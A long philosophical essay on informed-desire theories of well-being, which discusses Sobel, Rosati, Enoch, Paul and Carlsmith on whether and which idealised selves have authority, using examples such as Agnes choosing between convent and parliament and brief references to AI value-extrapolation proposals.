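Sobel's models concern how a judge gets her experience. Rosati also asks what sort of person could use it. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's article, gives the example of a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her informed self needs to empathise with her friends to understand fully how uncomfortable this makes them. If the woman herself has no empathy, the two already differ in a way that affects what they care about, so she may ask why she should listen to her informed self.

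Norlin contrasts choosing a life with choosing between licorice and peach ice cream. Which flavour someone eats makes no difference to the tastes she ends up with. But someone who chooses between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined insensitivity is deciding which sensibilities to develop and which to stifle. An ordinary person can fully appreciate either life only if she is already a certain sort of person. Anyone who could fully appreciate both would have to be so "chameleon-like" that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

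Agnes's judge needs enough patience and reverence to find it rewarding to repeat the same psalm a thousand times in the convent, and enough ambition to enjoy defeating a rival for a seat. If the judge takes on whichever traits suit the life she is considering, she will probably approve of each life in turn. If she keeps the same mixture of traits for both lives, a different mixture might have led her to prefer the other life.

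Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that trying to imagine such a judge leads to awkward problems, not that the judge is impossible. People sometimes manage part of the task, as when novelists write sympathetically about characters they would dislike. He also points out that Rosati's arguments apply only if full information means knowing everything about one's options. If it meant knowing everything the person herself is capable of knowing, Rosati might accept the account. That standard would be much less demanding for Agnes, but what she is capable of knowing also depends on how she has lived. At 22 she may be able to develop a taste for either life, but by 60 she may have lost the capacity for one of them.

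Loeb thinks the difficulty lies in what people want from these theories. He argues that no single theory can do justice to both of the intuitions behind them, one about motivation and the other about information. The two might conflict in Agnes's case, because every life added to her judge's experience improves the judge's information but may also make the judge less likely to be moved by what moves Agnes.

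Loeb also worries that an ordinary person would need lifetimes to learn enough. He thinks that requiring her to know only what science has discovered by her time would make her good depend implausibly on her date of birth. On that view, smoking might have been good for somebody in 1900 who would have given it up if she had known about lung cancer. Railton's fully informed A+ avoids this problem, but it is harder to be sure that he still resembles anyone in particular.

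### Choosing before living either life

Even if Sobel is wrong and a perfect judge could exist, Agnes has not lived either life and has to choose now. L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some such choices do not fit the usual way of deciding rationally, in which a person estimates how good each outcome would be for her and how likely it is. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches someone what it is like and she could not have learned this otherwise. Tasting a durian, a strong-smelling fruit, is an example. An experience is personally transformative if it changes someone deeply, including what she cares about most, and having a child can be transformative in both ways.

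Paul's most vivid case is an offer to become a vampire. All your friends who have accepted are delighted and urge you to join them. They admit that you can't understand what it is like until you become one, and you can't go back. You therefore can't work out how good it would be for you by imagining it. Your friends' delight is also hard to rely on as evidence, because becoming vampires may have given them a vampire's preferences. The concertgoer had much the same problem after her year of training with Hale.

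Finding out what she will feel doesn't remove the problem, because the experience changes her preferences as well as her knowledge. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist describes someone who knows that he will prefer to be unmarried if he marries, and married if he doesn't. He could be certain what both lives are like and still have no stable preference to guide him. Agnes, by contrast, expects to be glad whichever life she chooses, but her future preferences don't give her a common standard either.

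Zimmerman (2020) replies to the first half of the problem with a statistical model of how people evaluate unfamiliar things. People can infer how a new experience is likely to go from their past experience, their present preferences and what they know about how the world is organised. Agnes has never been a nun, but she has been silent for a day, lived by a timetable at school and shared a house with people she didn't choose. If she hated all of these, that is good evidence that she would hate the convent, at least at first. The model also allows for people who try something because they like novelty in general. Paul similarly suggests that a person might choose a transformative experience to discover what it is like and who she will become.

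Convents make newcomers spend a year or more as novices before they take vows. Agnes can learn a great deal in that time about the food, the company and her own patience, but she can't quite learn what it is like to have promised to stay for ever, because a novice knows that she can leave. And if her time as a novice changes her, she will have to use preferences that the convent has helped to form when she judges whether to stay.

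### Comparing only some of the lives

Sobel's argument is an obstacle to ranking all of a person's possible lives, but Agnes can rule some out without a full ranking. Suppose she is also considering a convent with a cruel abbess, and a career in fraud that would end in prison. As a nun, she would rank the four lives in the order good convent, cruel convent, parliament, prison. As a politician, she would put parliament first, then the good convent, the cruel convent and prison. We could say that one life is better for her than another if she would prefer it from every suitable point of view. Of the six pairs of lives, she would rank four the same way from both points of view. She would prefer the good convent to the cruel one, and any of the other three lives to prison.

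They disagree about whether the good convent is better than parliament, which was her original question. On this approach, it may be that neither life is better for her, even though they aren't equally good. That seems acceptable for a theory of well-being, just as a good definition of "tall" can leave borderline cases undecided. But the theory still has to specify which points of view are suitable. If we include an Agnes who has developed a passion for prisons, the points of view may disagree even about the easy comparisons. We could exclude her because prison is obviously bad, but then we are using a standard of value that didn't come from anybody's informed preferences.

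The post by crazy88 distinguishes a theory that defines what is good for someone from a method of finding out what is good for her. The theory has to give a plausible answer in every case, but the method may be worth having even if it sometimes goes wrong. Incomplete comparisons are therefore more useful for a method than for a theory. The post is about such a method, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an advanced AI should be guided by what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be.

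The post suggests replacing the single judge with a parliament, an idea it takes from Nick Bostrom. A computer would simulate versions of Agnes that started from different times and developed in different ways, and some of them would vote and trade. No member would have to live every life, so none would need amnesia, and voting would combine their views into one decision. If the members who are nuns care most about quiet and those who are politicians care most about being useful, they might agree that Agnes should run a small school in the country.

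The post admits that no member could compare her own life with all the others from experience, and that most of the seats might go to versions of Agnes who had gone mad. Even if everyone is sane, there may be many more ways to become a politician than to become a nun, and if each one gets a seat, the politicians will win easily for that reason alone. The post also says that accurate simulations might themselves be beings whose interests mattered.

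Carlsmith could use a parliament too, because his enlarged self developed in only one of the ways he might have. If a hundred other versions of him had developed separately and all preferred the machines of light to the puppies, he would have much better evidence that this preference doesn't depend on how one of them happened to develop. If fifty of them preferred the puppies, they wouldn't settle his choice, but he could still take their advice on anything they agreed about.

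### Reasonable desires and actual desires

A different response is to limit what the informed judge can recommend. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, accepts that Sobel and Rosati have refuted the usual account, since nobody can occupy conflicting points of view at once. He considers a fully informed person who converts to a religion. What this person knows makes the conversion reasonable but doesn't require it. The convert now wants his original self to convert too. The original may find this unreasonable, even if he is told truthfully that his better-informed self recommends it.

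Shemmer concludes that an adviser can reasonably want someone to have a desire only if that person has a reasonable way to acquire it, which depends on what the adviser could reliably convey to her. The person advised doesn't have to follow the justification herself, but someone she has good reason to trust must be able to. If Agnes's informed self has learned that Agnes sleeps badly after every public argument, she can explain why this counts against politics. But if the informed self simply came to love the convent by living there, and can say only that it is wonderful once you are used to it, she can't make it reasonable for Agnes to want the same thing. The enlarged self's advice to Carlsmith also looks doubtful on this standard, because that self admits it can't explain the appeal of the machines to him.

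Shemmer thinks this version escapes Sobel's and Rosati's objection, but he doesn't think it gives a satisfying account of a person's good, because it conflicts with ordinary intuitions. For example, it implies that music wouldn't be good for someone who has never heard any if nobody could give her a convincing reason to want it beforehand, which seems odd. He concludes that we must give up either such intuitions or the theory that bases well-being on desires.

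Sobel (1998), in *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration*, writes that a person's good can plausibly be constructed from her preferences only if some suitably idealised point of view exists. He also thinks that the limitations a full information theory removes are part of what enables people to value things as they do. Murphy (1999) compares this objection to a well-known complaint about John Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own place in it. Critics said that people without any particular attachments are too abstract to make this choice. Murphy disagrees with Sobel that an idealised point of view is needed, and proposes to base well-being on what people actually desire. He concludes that the arguments for consulting an informed self were never strong enough to justify the trouble it causes.

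A theory of actual desires can handle many apparent counterexamples in which people want things that are bad for them, as Lonnie wanted milk. Drinking the milk would satisfy Lonnie's craving but frustrate his stronger desire to feel better, so it would be bad for him overall. We can explain this without appealing to what an idealised Lonnie would want, because his mistake was about means. The theory is less helpful when someone's desires about ends would change if she knew more, as with a person who has never heard music and doesn't want to.

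Agnes would no longer have to imagine living every life, but she would still have to decide which of her actual desires matter. If only her desires at 22 count, thirty happy years in parliament might do her little good because she wanted something else when she was young. If her later desires count too, each life would give her different desires, and she is again in a position like that of the man wondering whether to marry.

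Carlsmith wants a world of happy puppies, but he also wants to avoid making a terrible mistake, and he may want to be guided by whoever understands the options best. If the last two desires are among his strongest actual desires, he can't satisfy them without asking what a better-informed version of himself would choose.

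## Which idealised self counts, and why should it have authority?

Carlsmith may want guidance from a better-informed version of himself, but he could have developed into many such versions, and he has met only one. He needs a way to tell which of them to listen to, and a reason to listen to any of them. A value realist can say that someone who knows more about the machines of light is more likely to be right about their value. An idealising subjectivist can't give this reason, since on that view the machines would be valuable because the idealised self favours them.

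### The watch and the lottery machine

In *Why idealize?*, the philosopher David Enoch (2005) turned this into a challenge. It makes sense to charge your watch's battery, because a charged watch is more likely to show the right time. But suppose the right time were simply whatever your watch showed. Then a watch with a dying battery would also be right, and charging it couldn't make it more accurate. Similarly, if a person's responses make things valuable for her, it is hard to see why anyone should improve those responses first.

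A lottery machine works like the second watch. A number wins because the machine drew it, so nobody can make the machine more accurate by repairing it. People still inspect lottery machines because they want the draw to be fair. A subjectivist might likewise want to improve people's responses for some reason other than accuracy about value, and Enoch asks what that reason could be.

As Sobel reports the argument, subjectivists face a dilemma. They could let people's actual desires settle what is good for them, which would be natural for a subjectivist but gives absurd results. In an example of Bernard Williams's, a man wants to drink what is in his glass because he thinks it is gin, but it is petrol. Subjectivists could instead appeal to informed desires, which give more sensible results, but then they have to explain why informed desires should count.

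Enoch thinks defenders of idealisation can't justify it just by pointing to its sensible results, since philosophers could invent any number of theories that gave the same ones. David Lewis had suggested a better explanation, that we already treat informed responses as authoritative in everyday life. For example, someone who wonders whether she would like living by the sea tries to imagine it properly, including the winters. Enoch replies that people do this because they assume, perhaps wrongly, that there is an independent fact about value and that careful imagination will help them find it. If so, the practice suggests that imagination tracks value and doesn't support the view that imagination creates it.

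A subjectivist might admit that ordinary talk about value assumes independent facts, and propose a replacement that keeps the useful parts of our practice. Enoch concedes that his argument doesn't damage this kind of proposal. Brandt made one when he proposed replacing "good" with "rationally desired", and Sobel counts Lewis, Railton and Williams as revisers too. Enoch's challenge therefore applies to fewer theories than it first seemed to.

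### Wanting the real cottage

Sobel answers that the improvements do aim at accuracy, but about what the options are like rather than how good they are. He compares them to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order so that her toothpaste doesn't always spoil the same flavour. These steps give her a more accurate impression of each flavour without assuming which one she ought to prefer.

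He thinks that a desire based on a false picture is, in a sense, not a desire for the thing itself. Suppose a man longs for a cottage he has seen in photographs, unaware that goods trains pass the bedroom window all night. He wants the cottage in a way, but he is attracted to a quiet cottage that doesn't exist. If he would lose interest after one night there, a subjectivist can disregard his longing without claiming that noise is bad regardless of what anyone wants.

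Sobel also answers the suspicion that subjectivists rigged the procedure to produce answers they had already chosen. A common complaint about informed desires is that nobody can tell what a highly idealised person would want. Someone trying to rig the results would be unlikely to choose a procedure whose results are so hard to predict.

Sobel discusses a limitation of the ice-cream test. The taster presumably wanted a flavour she would enjoy all along, in which case the test only helps her find a means to an end she already had. Sobel replies that Enoch can't use this objection, because Enoch would also demand a justification from a subjectivist who let information correct people's means but not their ends. This is a fair reply to Enoch, but the limitation still matters for Carlsmith's problem, which is about ends.

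The test also leaves the taster's sense of taste unchanged, whereas thirty years in a convent may change Agnes's tastes as well as inform them, and growing a brain the size of a galaxy almost certainly would. Sobel's rationale supports the new desires only to the extent that they came from an accurate view of the options. If the process changed someone's desires in some other way, we have no more reason to think that her new desires are for the cottage as it really is than that her old ones were.

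### An authority the person could accept

Enoch also argues that subjectivists should start from a person's actual desires, because they want her good to suit her as she is, not an improved version of her. Sobel answers that people seldom regard their better-informed desires as alien. A traveller who asks the locals where to eat, for example, still regards the desire she forms from their advice as her own. But people can feel alienated from desires they actually have, such as an unwanted craving for cigarettes.

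Connie Rosati defended a position between these two in 1996. On her view, as Sobel describes it, idealised desires count only if they arise under conditions that the person finds authoritative, at least when she is sober and aware. Suppose Agnes, thinking clearly, agrees that what she would want after a month as a guest in the convent should guide her, but sees no reason to care what she would want after a month of hypnosis. Then the desires she would have after her stay count, but those she would have after hypnosis don't. Sobel would resist this proposal, but he thinks that if the aim is to avoid alienating a person from her own good, it is much better than deferring to all her actual desires.

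Under Rosati's requirement, having more information isn't enough to give the enlarged self authority over Carlsmith. A clear-headed Carlsmith would have to accept the process that created that self, and he knows little about the process except that it involved extensive cognitive enhancement.

After Sobel's reply, Enoch returns in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* to the fact that philosophers who base value on our responses usually count only some of our actual responses. Philosophers still dispute whether accuracy justifies this. A critic can ask why a desire's accuracy should matter if desiring something is what makes it good. Sobel can answer that an inaccurate desire isn't properly for that thing at all, which seems right about the cottage.

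Even if Sobel is right, his rationale covers only information and experience. Many theories also require the idealised person to be calm, coherent or kind. But if two people have slept in the cottage, the calm one doesn't necessarily have a more accurate idea of it than the excitable one, so a theory that prefers calm needs another reason for doing so. The philosopher Dale Dorsey thinks critics and defenders of idealisation have both overlooked how different its roles can be. He argues that subjectivism requires us to idealise people's attitudes, though not in the way most subjectivists suppose.

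### Why people are harder to improve than Clippy

Carlsmith imagines a robot called Clippy, which wants only to make paperclips. Its programmers wrote this goal in a "utility function slot" in its software. They could give Clippy more knowledge and intelligence, then check the slot to make sure it still wanted paperclips. If people had such slots, we could easily tell an improvement that preserved someone's values from one that replaced them. We would also have little use for idealised selves, because we could find out what someone valued by reading her slot.

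Carlsmith assumes that people aren't like this. Their beliefs, feelings, habits and principles are mixed up together, and often conflict. The idealising subjectivist wants a procedure that turns this mixture into a coherent set of values. We can't require that the procedure leave the person's real values unchanged, because on this view her real values are whatever the procedure produces. We also can't check the result against an independent truth about value. But the procedure needs some restriction, since enough blows to the head or rewiring of the brain could turn Carlsmith into a creature that lived to eat bricks.

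### The novel that turns its readers into egoists

Brain surgery is easy to rule out, but Carlsmith gives a harder example, a novel that contains no falsehoods or straightforward logical errors, yet regularly turns readers into egoists, who care only about their own interests. Suppose you think of yourself as an altruist and learn that the novel would convert you too. Does your idealisation procedure include reading it?

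Suppose you know that reading a certain text would convert you to a new way of living. Afterwards you would say that it had opened your eyes, but you would say that whether it had shown you a better way to live or had brainwashed you. So knowing that you would be converted doesn't help you decide what to make of the conversion.

Carlsmith considers a possible test, from a discussion with Carl Shulman, in which it counts against the legitimacy of a method of persuasion if the method would have worked whatever its content. Suppose a fiery speaker can convince his audience of anything. If he convinces you that you should live for others, but could just as easily have convinced you that you should live for yourself, his success seems to have little to do with what he said.

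The test gives the right result for Bob, but it rules out too much. People usually grow attached to the town where they were born, and would have grown just as attached to another town if they had been born there. This process is to some extent indifferent to its content, yet few people would call it brainwashing. The test also allows too much. The egoist novel may convert readers because of its particular content, in which case it passes the test, but it might still be a very specific and effective way of manipulating people.

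A realist can explain why the test matters. If Bob could convince you of anything, your agreement is no evidence that he is right, which was also the worry about the concertgoer's year of training under Hale. But this explanation assumes an independent truth for Bob to be right or wrong about, and a subjectivist doesn't believe there is one about final value. The subjectivist can still adopt the test, but has to justify it in some other way, perhaps by saying that people dislike having their views depend on whoever spoke to them last.

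Another of Carlsmith's examples, also suggested by Shulman, is a machine that produces bliss. People who spend time in it come to regard being in it as the highest good, because their brains receive very strong reward signals. These signals are the same kind as those from travel, good food or falling in love. Someone who now cares about things besides pleasure learns that the machine would change her mind. She could conclude that the machine's users are addicted, or that they have discovered how good pleasure can be.

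Other evidence might help her. Suppose a critic shows that the novel persuades readers by giving every generous character an irritating voice. If readers who learn this lose their egoism, that is a good sign that the novel manipulated them. Betty, in Carlsmith's earlier example, would similarly reject her enthusiasm for a cause if she learned that it came from a wish to impress a friend. It would be more reassuring if the novel's readers kept their egoism, and if people who read only a plain summary of the arguments were often persuaded too.

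But neither sign is conclusive. A thorough enough conversion could also make people indifferent to how it happened. And some real insights can't be conveyed in a summary, such as learning to love pineapple by tasting it.

### Procedures that ignore the person's own view

If the subjectivist can't tell insight from manipulation case by case, perhaps a correct procedure could distinguish them in advance. Carlsmith considers three kinds of candidate, starting with those that philosophers could justify without consulting the attitudes of the person being idealised. He thinks full information is the most promising of these.

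One argument for full information is that it prevents mistakes about means, such as Alfred's when he tried to make a robot puppy happy. But of the eight cases Carlsmith gives to show the appeal of idealising, Alfred's is basically the only one that straightforwardly involves such a mistake. In another, Giovanni thinks that it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, that it is permissible to buy the suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child, and that there is no morally relevant difference between these choices. These convictions are inconsistent, and Giovanni could know everything about drowning, suits and charities without knowing which to give up.

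A different argument is that a fully informed person has no reason to put off deciding until she learns more, because she already has all the information there is. Carlsmith is sympathetic to this, but he points out that subjectivists should never have expected information to help them much. Many of them follow Hume in thinking that facts alone can't determine what we should want for its own sake, and it is hard to see why having all the facts would change that.

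Full information may also change someone a great deal. Carlsmith imagines a person deciding whether to put down her dog, and asks if she should consult the dog's closest counterpart with a galaxy-sized brain. It would be odd to give this creature much authority over the dog's life, and he wonders what makes the human case different. One possible answer is that people, unlike dogs, sometimes ask for this sort of advice about themselves. But that answer relies on the person's own attitudes, which this kind of procedure was supposed to avoid relying on.

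If information isn't enough, the theory has to describe the idealised person in more detail, and that description will depend on value judgements. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to forgive her brother for cheating their mother. In a calm mood she would forgive him, and in an angry one she wouldn't. Philosophers usually prefer the calm mood because they think anger distorts judgement. But she might think her anger helps her take the wrong seriously and calm makes her complacent. We can't tell from the facts about her brother which mood to trust. To call either one a bias, we seem to need an opinion about how much the wrong matters.

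The same difficulty affects the search for reflective equilibrium between principles and particular judgements, because the theory has to specify how much weight to give a simple principle against a strong intuition. Carlsmith discusses the suggestion that we use whatever weights work best in physics or mathematics, where we can check the results. He replies that simplicity may be a good guide in physics because the truth there is often simple. If there is no independent truth about value, the success of simple theories in physics is no reason to prefer simple values.

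### Procedures the person favours

Carlsmith next considers letting the person's actual attitudes determine the idealisation. On this approach, your idealised self should be calm because you trust yourself more when you are calm. If you wish you were more compassionate, your idealised self is more compassionate. This suits subjectivism well. Yudkowsky's proposal works partly in this way, since it consults people as they would be if they were more the people they wished to be.

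People are as confused about which procedure should idealise their preferences as they are about everything else. Someone may want to be guided by her most compassionate self in church and by her most hard-headed self at work. Telling her to use the best procedure wouldn't resolve this conflict, just as telling a club that disagrees about voting systems to vote under the best one wouldn't help the club. Her answers may also depend on the weather or on which books she has read lately, and so may her view of which answer best represents her.

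It also isn't clear why her views about procedures should overrule her other desires. Carlsmith's Harriet has a sadistic wish for her co-worker to fail, and she wishes she didn't. Most people would side with the second wish, but it too is just one of Harriet's desires. Suppose she also loves dancing but wishes she didn't, because her parents taught her that it was vulgar. Many people would side with her love of dancing. If we justify treating the two cases differently by saying that cruelty is bad and dancing isn't, we are relying on our own values and not on Harriet's wishes about her desires.

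Even someone with a single, settled view about procedures could be wrong, but this approach doesn't allow for that. Suppose she trusts a certain method of moral reflection and then learns that it would lead her to stop caring about her children. She would reasonably take this as an objection to the method. But if her present trust gives the method its authority, the method overrides her love for her children. Others may favour procedures that fix their beliefs very early and leave them permanently deceived. We want to say that they wouldn't choose those procedures if they understood them better, but that already appeals to what improved versions of them would choose.

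### Procedures an improved person would favour

That appeal is circular if we take it literally. It would mean that the right way to improve someone is the way she would choose after being improved in the right way.

We need to require more of a procedure than that whoever goes through it would endorse having done so, because that test is far too easy to pass. If someone brainwashes Carlsmith into wanting only paperclips, he will probably be glad of it, since he will believe it showed him how much paperclips matter. The egoist novel also passes the test, and any thorough enough form of indoctrination might too.

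Some mixture of actual and idealised attitudes might avoid both problems. Rosati's requirement is already a mixture, since the person whose acceptance counts is at least sober and aware. But it is hard to say where the improvements should stop. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of himself who think for a thousand years, and who may take a step of reasoning only if another ten copies would endorse it after thinking about that step for a thousand years. He could then ask why there shouldn't be a hundred copies, or another set to check the checkers. Wherever the improvements stop, it seems that a mistake might have got through.

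He explains that this complaint doesn't apply to methods people could actually use. A hospital asks for a second opinion, and sometimes a third, then operates because another wouldn't be worth the time or money. A subjectivist can't justify stopping in the same way, because the procedure's output is supposed to be the truth about what is valuable for someone. If a slightly longer procedure would have given a different output, the subjectivist has to explain why the shorter one had the authority to settle the matter.

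### The same books in a different order

Two procedures that provide the same information may still give different results. Suppose a woman with no firm views reads the egoist novel and the memoirs of a nurse who spent her life in refugee camps. On some scale of her sympathies, whichever book she reads first moves her six points towards its outlook. It also makes her more sceptical of the other book, which then moves her only four points back. She ends up two points towards the outlook of the book she read first. She has read both books in either case, so we can't choose which version of her to consult by requiring full information.

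Factual beliefs need not depend on the order in which evidence arrives. The judge who checked an adviser's ten verdicts multiplied her odds by 1.8 for each correct one, and would have multiplied them by 0.2 for a wrong one. The product is the same whether the wrong verdict comes first or last. The order does influence real people, but we can call this a mistake because we have a rule for what they should have concluded. We have no such rule for the woman and her two books, so we have to ask which of her idealised selves to trust.

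We could average the results of the two orders. But this would be another choice of procedure, and it would leave her exactly where she started, so reading the books would have made no difference.

Carlsmith points out that in much of ordinary life, people's values depend on accidents. In his example, you meet Suzy, who admires the Stoics, and go with her to Delaware when she starts medical training. You start reading Seneca and make friends with libertarians. If you had met somebody else, you might now have quite different values. Such accidents may or may not matter less as people learn more.

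### Ten procedures and two strange worlds

One hope is for convergence, meaning that different procedures, or different people, reach the same verdict. If every reasonable procedure led to the same values, nobody would need to decide which was correct. Carlsmith thinks this might happen, though he gives no strong reason to expect it. He also thinks partial agreement could be useful. It seems unlikely, for example, that many of his idealised selves would want to torture cats.

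Suppose Carlsmith has ten reasonable procedures for idealising himself. The resulting selves all reject a world full of torture, but six prefer the machines of light and four prefer another world he finds equally baffling, such as one made of slowly turning crystals.

If one of these ten procedures is right, he can reject the world of torture without knowing which one it is. The verdict is also the same however he weights the procedures. The ten selves might agree on other things. If they all ranked both the light and the crystals above the puppies, he would have a strong reason to give up the puppies, even though he couldn't say which strange world should replace them.

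He can conclude much less from the split of six to four. It doesn't mean there is a 60% chance that the machines are better, because the list isn't a random sample. One of the four procedures that favour the crystals might come in four slightly different versions. If he counts these separately, the crystals win by seven to six, only because he divided the list more finely.

He could also consider how strongly each self feels. Suppose each of the six gives the machines 10 points and the crystals 9, while each of the four gives the crystals 10 and the machines 0. The machines average 6 points and the crystals 9.4, so the minority's choice wins, as long as a point means the same to every self. But the selves may have no common scale, and Carlsmith would have to choose how to compare their preferences, just as he had to choose the procedures.

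The verdict against torture also depends on which procedures are included. Adding an eleventh that produces a lover of torture would end the agreement. Carlsmith could refuse to call that procedure reasonable, but if his only objection is that it leads to a love of torture, he is using his present hatred of torture to choose the procedures. Many people would happily do the same, but the agreement among the remaining ten would then partly result from his selection, so he couldn't treat it as wholly independent support for his view.

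A realist should be careful about trusting agreement too, because the ten selves all began as Carlsmith and may have inherited the same errors. Carlsmith also imagines an idea so infectious that it convinces every version of him on the way to full information, whatever precautions he takes. His idealised selves would then agree completely. A realist could say that they had all gone wrong, but it isn't clear how an idealising subjectivist could.

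### Should one bet on convergence?

Someone unsure whether different procedures of reflection converge might still argue that she should act as if they do and defer to one of them. If they converge, she would miss something important by sticking to her present convictions. If they don't, no outcome is better than any other, so she loses nothing by deferring.

Lukas Gloor, who has written a series of essays on moral anti-realism, thinks this argument works only for people whose values are still largely undefined. If a woman has thought hard about her altruism and is committed to it, she could defer to a procedure that makes her an egoist. She would then have lost something she thought worth fighting for, and if procedures don't converge, it would be no comfort that others would have led elsewhere. Gloor argues that this possible loss is of the same kind as the possible gain from convergence.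 Convergence is attractive because people who reflect as well as they can feel drawn to certain goals, and she already feels drawn to hers in that way.

We can put this in numbers. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance of convergence, in which case deferring would gain her 10 units of whatever she cares about. If there is no convergence, deferring would cost her L units. The expected gain from deferring is then

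0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × L

The bet has an expected gain of 3 only if L is zero. If L is more than about 4.3, she should keep her convictions. Someone with no firm views about value may have an L close to zero, and should probably defer. For a committed altruist whose L is 8, deferring has an expected loss of 2.6.

These units measure gains and losses by her present values. Reflection might revise those values, but she has to decide with the ones she has. Gloor suggests that people like her could use conservative procedures, which they don't expect to change their thinking drastically. An altruist might use one to work out her views on population ethics, provided it doesn't change her altruism. Carlsmith replies that such caution might be reasonable for almost everybody, including people who are very unsure of their values.

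### Living with several idealised selves

If the procedures don't converge, a subjectivist could tolerate the disagreement. Some men are clearly bald, even though nobody can say exactly how few hairs make a man bald. Similarly, torture could be clearly bad for Carlsmith even if some comparisons between strange worlds had no answer. This is a reasonable defence of the theory, but it helps less with the decision, because borderline cases of baldness seldom matter much. The enlarged self, however, thinks that choosing the wrong world would be a terrible mistake, and the selves who love crystals may think the same about the machines.

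A more active response lets the actual person choose which idealised self has authority. On one recent proposal, she should follow the instructions of whichever idealised self she would choose if she were aware of them all. The chosen self is like a trustee, who acts on his own judgement of her interests rather than just carrying out her present wishes. Agnes, for example, might look at her fully informed selves, find the nun admirable and the politician a little frightening, and entrust her life to the nun.

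Agnes can make the final choice among her idealised selves even though her ignorance was the reason for idealising. By this stage every candidate is fully informed and coherent, so her ignorance can't lead her to one who confuses gin with petrol. Letting her choose also keeps her good connected to what she cares about now. A vote among all her idealised selves might do this less well, because she would have no practical way of finding out the result, and if she did find out, she might not be moved by a compromise among strangers who voted for incompatible reasons.

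The proposal seems to work better for Agnes than for Carlsmith. She has met nuns and politicians, so she has some idea of what she would be choosing. Carlsmith would have to compare selves whose central concepts he lacks, and he may end up choosing one for a superficial reason, such as its kind manner. If we give him enough understanding to compare them properly, he is no longer the actual Carlsmith, and we would need to explain why this particular improved version of him should choose.

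Carlsmith goes further. He thinks idealising subjectivists often treat the idealised self as realists treat the truth about value, as something already out there to discover and obey. To show what is wrong with this, he imagines someone who believes that she should do whatever she would do with full information, and who then gets full information. To find out what she should do, she has to know what she would do, but what she would do is try to do what she should. Learning more can't get her out of this circle, because she already knows everything, so she has to make up her mind.

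If even a fully informed person has to choose for herself, Carlsmith sees no reason for people to wait for full information before they start choosing. He concludes that idealised selves are advisers, whom people can trust to different degrees. A friend of his was distressed that his own idealised self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith thinks the friend could refuse to follow such a self. If he would become like Voldemort under certain conditions, that is one more fact about him, and he can decide how to respond to it.

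This view weakens one reason for accepting idealising subjectivism, which is that it explains how people can be wrong about their own values. Carlsmith can still be wrong about means, as Alfred was. But if his enlarged self tells him he is wrong about ends, that judgment has only as much authority as he chooses to give it. He also has to explain how such a choice could avoid being arbitrary if no standard governs it, and he admits that he has no worked-out reply. He thinks these choices at least differ from picking one of two identical tins of soup, because the person making them cares about the result. Some philosophers will object that nothing makes a choice right if nothing could show it to be wrong.

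Carlsmith says he sometimes consults a "ghost" version of himself, which can go anywhere in space and time, has unlimited patience, and can see how things would have turned out if he had acted differently. He trusts the ghost partly because it isn't much more intelligent than he is. He then imagines letting it copy itself, redesign its own mind and found a civilisation. He still wishes the ghosts well, but as they become harder to understand, he becomes less sure that he should follow them. At some point, asking whether they have gone wrong feels to him more like making a decision than trying to discover something.

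The ghost could tell him a lot about the puppies, including whether they would still be happy in a hundred years. But he has stipulated that it can't comprehend anything he couldn't comprehend himself, so the machines of light would puzzle it as much as they puzzle him. He has the least reason to trust the advisers who do understand the machines.

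## What must a judge understand about a decision to assess it?

Carlsmith can't follow the reasoning of any adviser who understands the machines of light. He might not need to rely on advisers if he could learn enough about the enlarged self's decision to assess it himself. To see how much he would have to learn, we can start with an ordinary person's decision.

### Knowing, understanding and agreeing

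George is 78 and has a small, slow-growing tumour in his prostate. His doctor recommends regular tests instead of an operation. George's daughter Ruth wants to know whether this is a good decision.

Ruth's friend, a cancer nurse, looks at the file and tells her the doctor is right. If the nurse is reliable, Ruth now knows that the decision is good, but she doesn't know why the doctor made it.

Then she reads the doctor's letter. His reasons are George's age, the tumour's slow growth, and the risk that an operation would leave George incontinent. Ruth can repeat these reasons to her brother, but she can't see why slow growth is a reason to leave a cancer in, because she has always heard that people should have one out as early as possible. If her brother asked whether the doctor would give the same advice to a man of 50, she would have to guess.

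The doctor later explains that the tumour would probably take longer to harm George than George is likely to live. An operation would probably spoil some of the years he has left without giving him more. Ruth now understands why the doctor's reasons favour waiting, and she can work out that a man of 50 might be better off with the operation. But she can understand these reasons without endorsing them. Her father lies awake thinking about the cancer, and she may disagree with the decision because she thinks the doctor has given this too little weight.

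Her brother might instead endorse the reasons in the letter as soon as he reads them, because he likes anything that keeps their father out of hospital. He could do so without understanding them any better than Ruth did at first.

### Hills's six abilities

Ruth knew the doctor's reasons before she understood them. The philosopher Alison Hills examined this difference for moral judgements in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). She later used the example of a rise in sales tax, which someone judges to be unjust because it makes poorer people pay a higher rate of tax than richer people. According to Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, a person who understands why the rise is unjust makes the right judgement, identifies the right reason for it, and can do six things in suitable circumstances:

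1. follow someone else's explanation of why the rise is unjust;
2. explain it in her own words;
3. conclude that the rise is unjust, or probably is, when she learns how it affects poorer people;
4. reach the right conclusion about a similar case in which the reasons are slightly different;
5. give the right explanation when she learns only that the rise is unjust;
6. give the right explanation for the verdict on the similar case.

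Asking about a similar case shows whether someone has only memorised an answer. She can recite that the sales tax is unjust because it burdens the poor. But to judge a proposal to tax only yacht sales, she has to realise that the objection was to the burden on the poor and not to taxing sales.

In *Cognitivism about Moral Judgement*, Hills (2015) adds that a person needs each ability only to some extent. She compares understanding to know-how, which people usually acquire by practice and seldom just by listening. Ruth's talk with the doctor was enough because she already knew a lot about illness and her father.

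On Hills's account, nobody can understand why a claim is true if it is false. So if the doctor should have operated, Ruth can't understand why waiting is right. She can still understand why his reasons count in favour of waiting, and why he thought they were enough. A judge who hasn't yet reached a verdict should aim for this more modest understanding, because otherwise she would need to know that the decision was right before she could claim to understand it.

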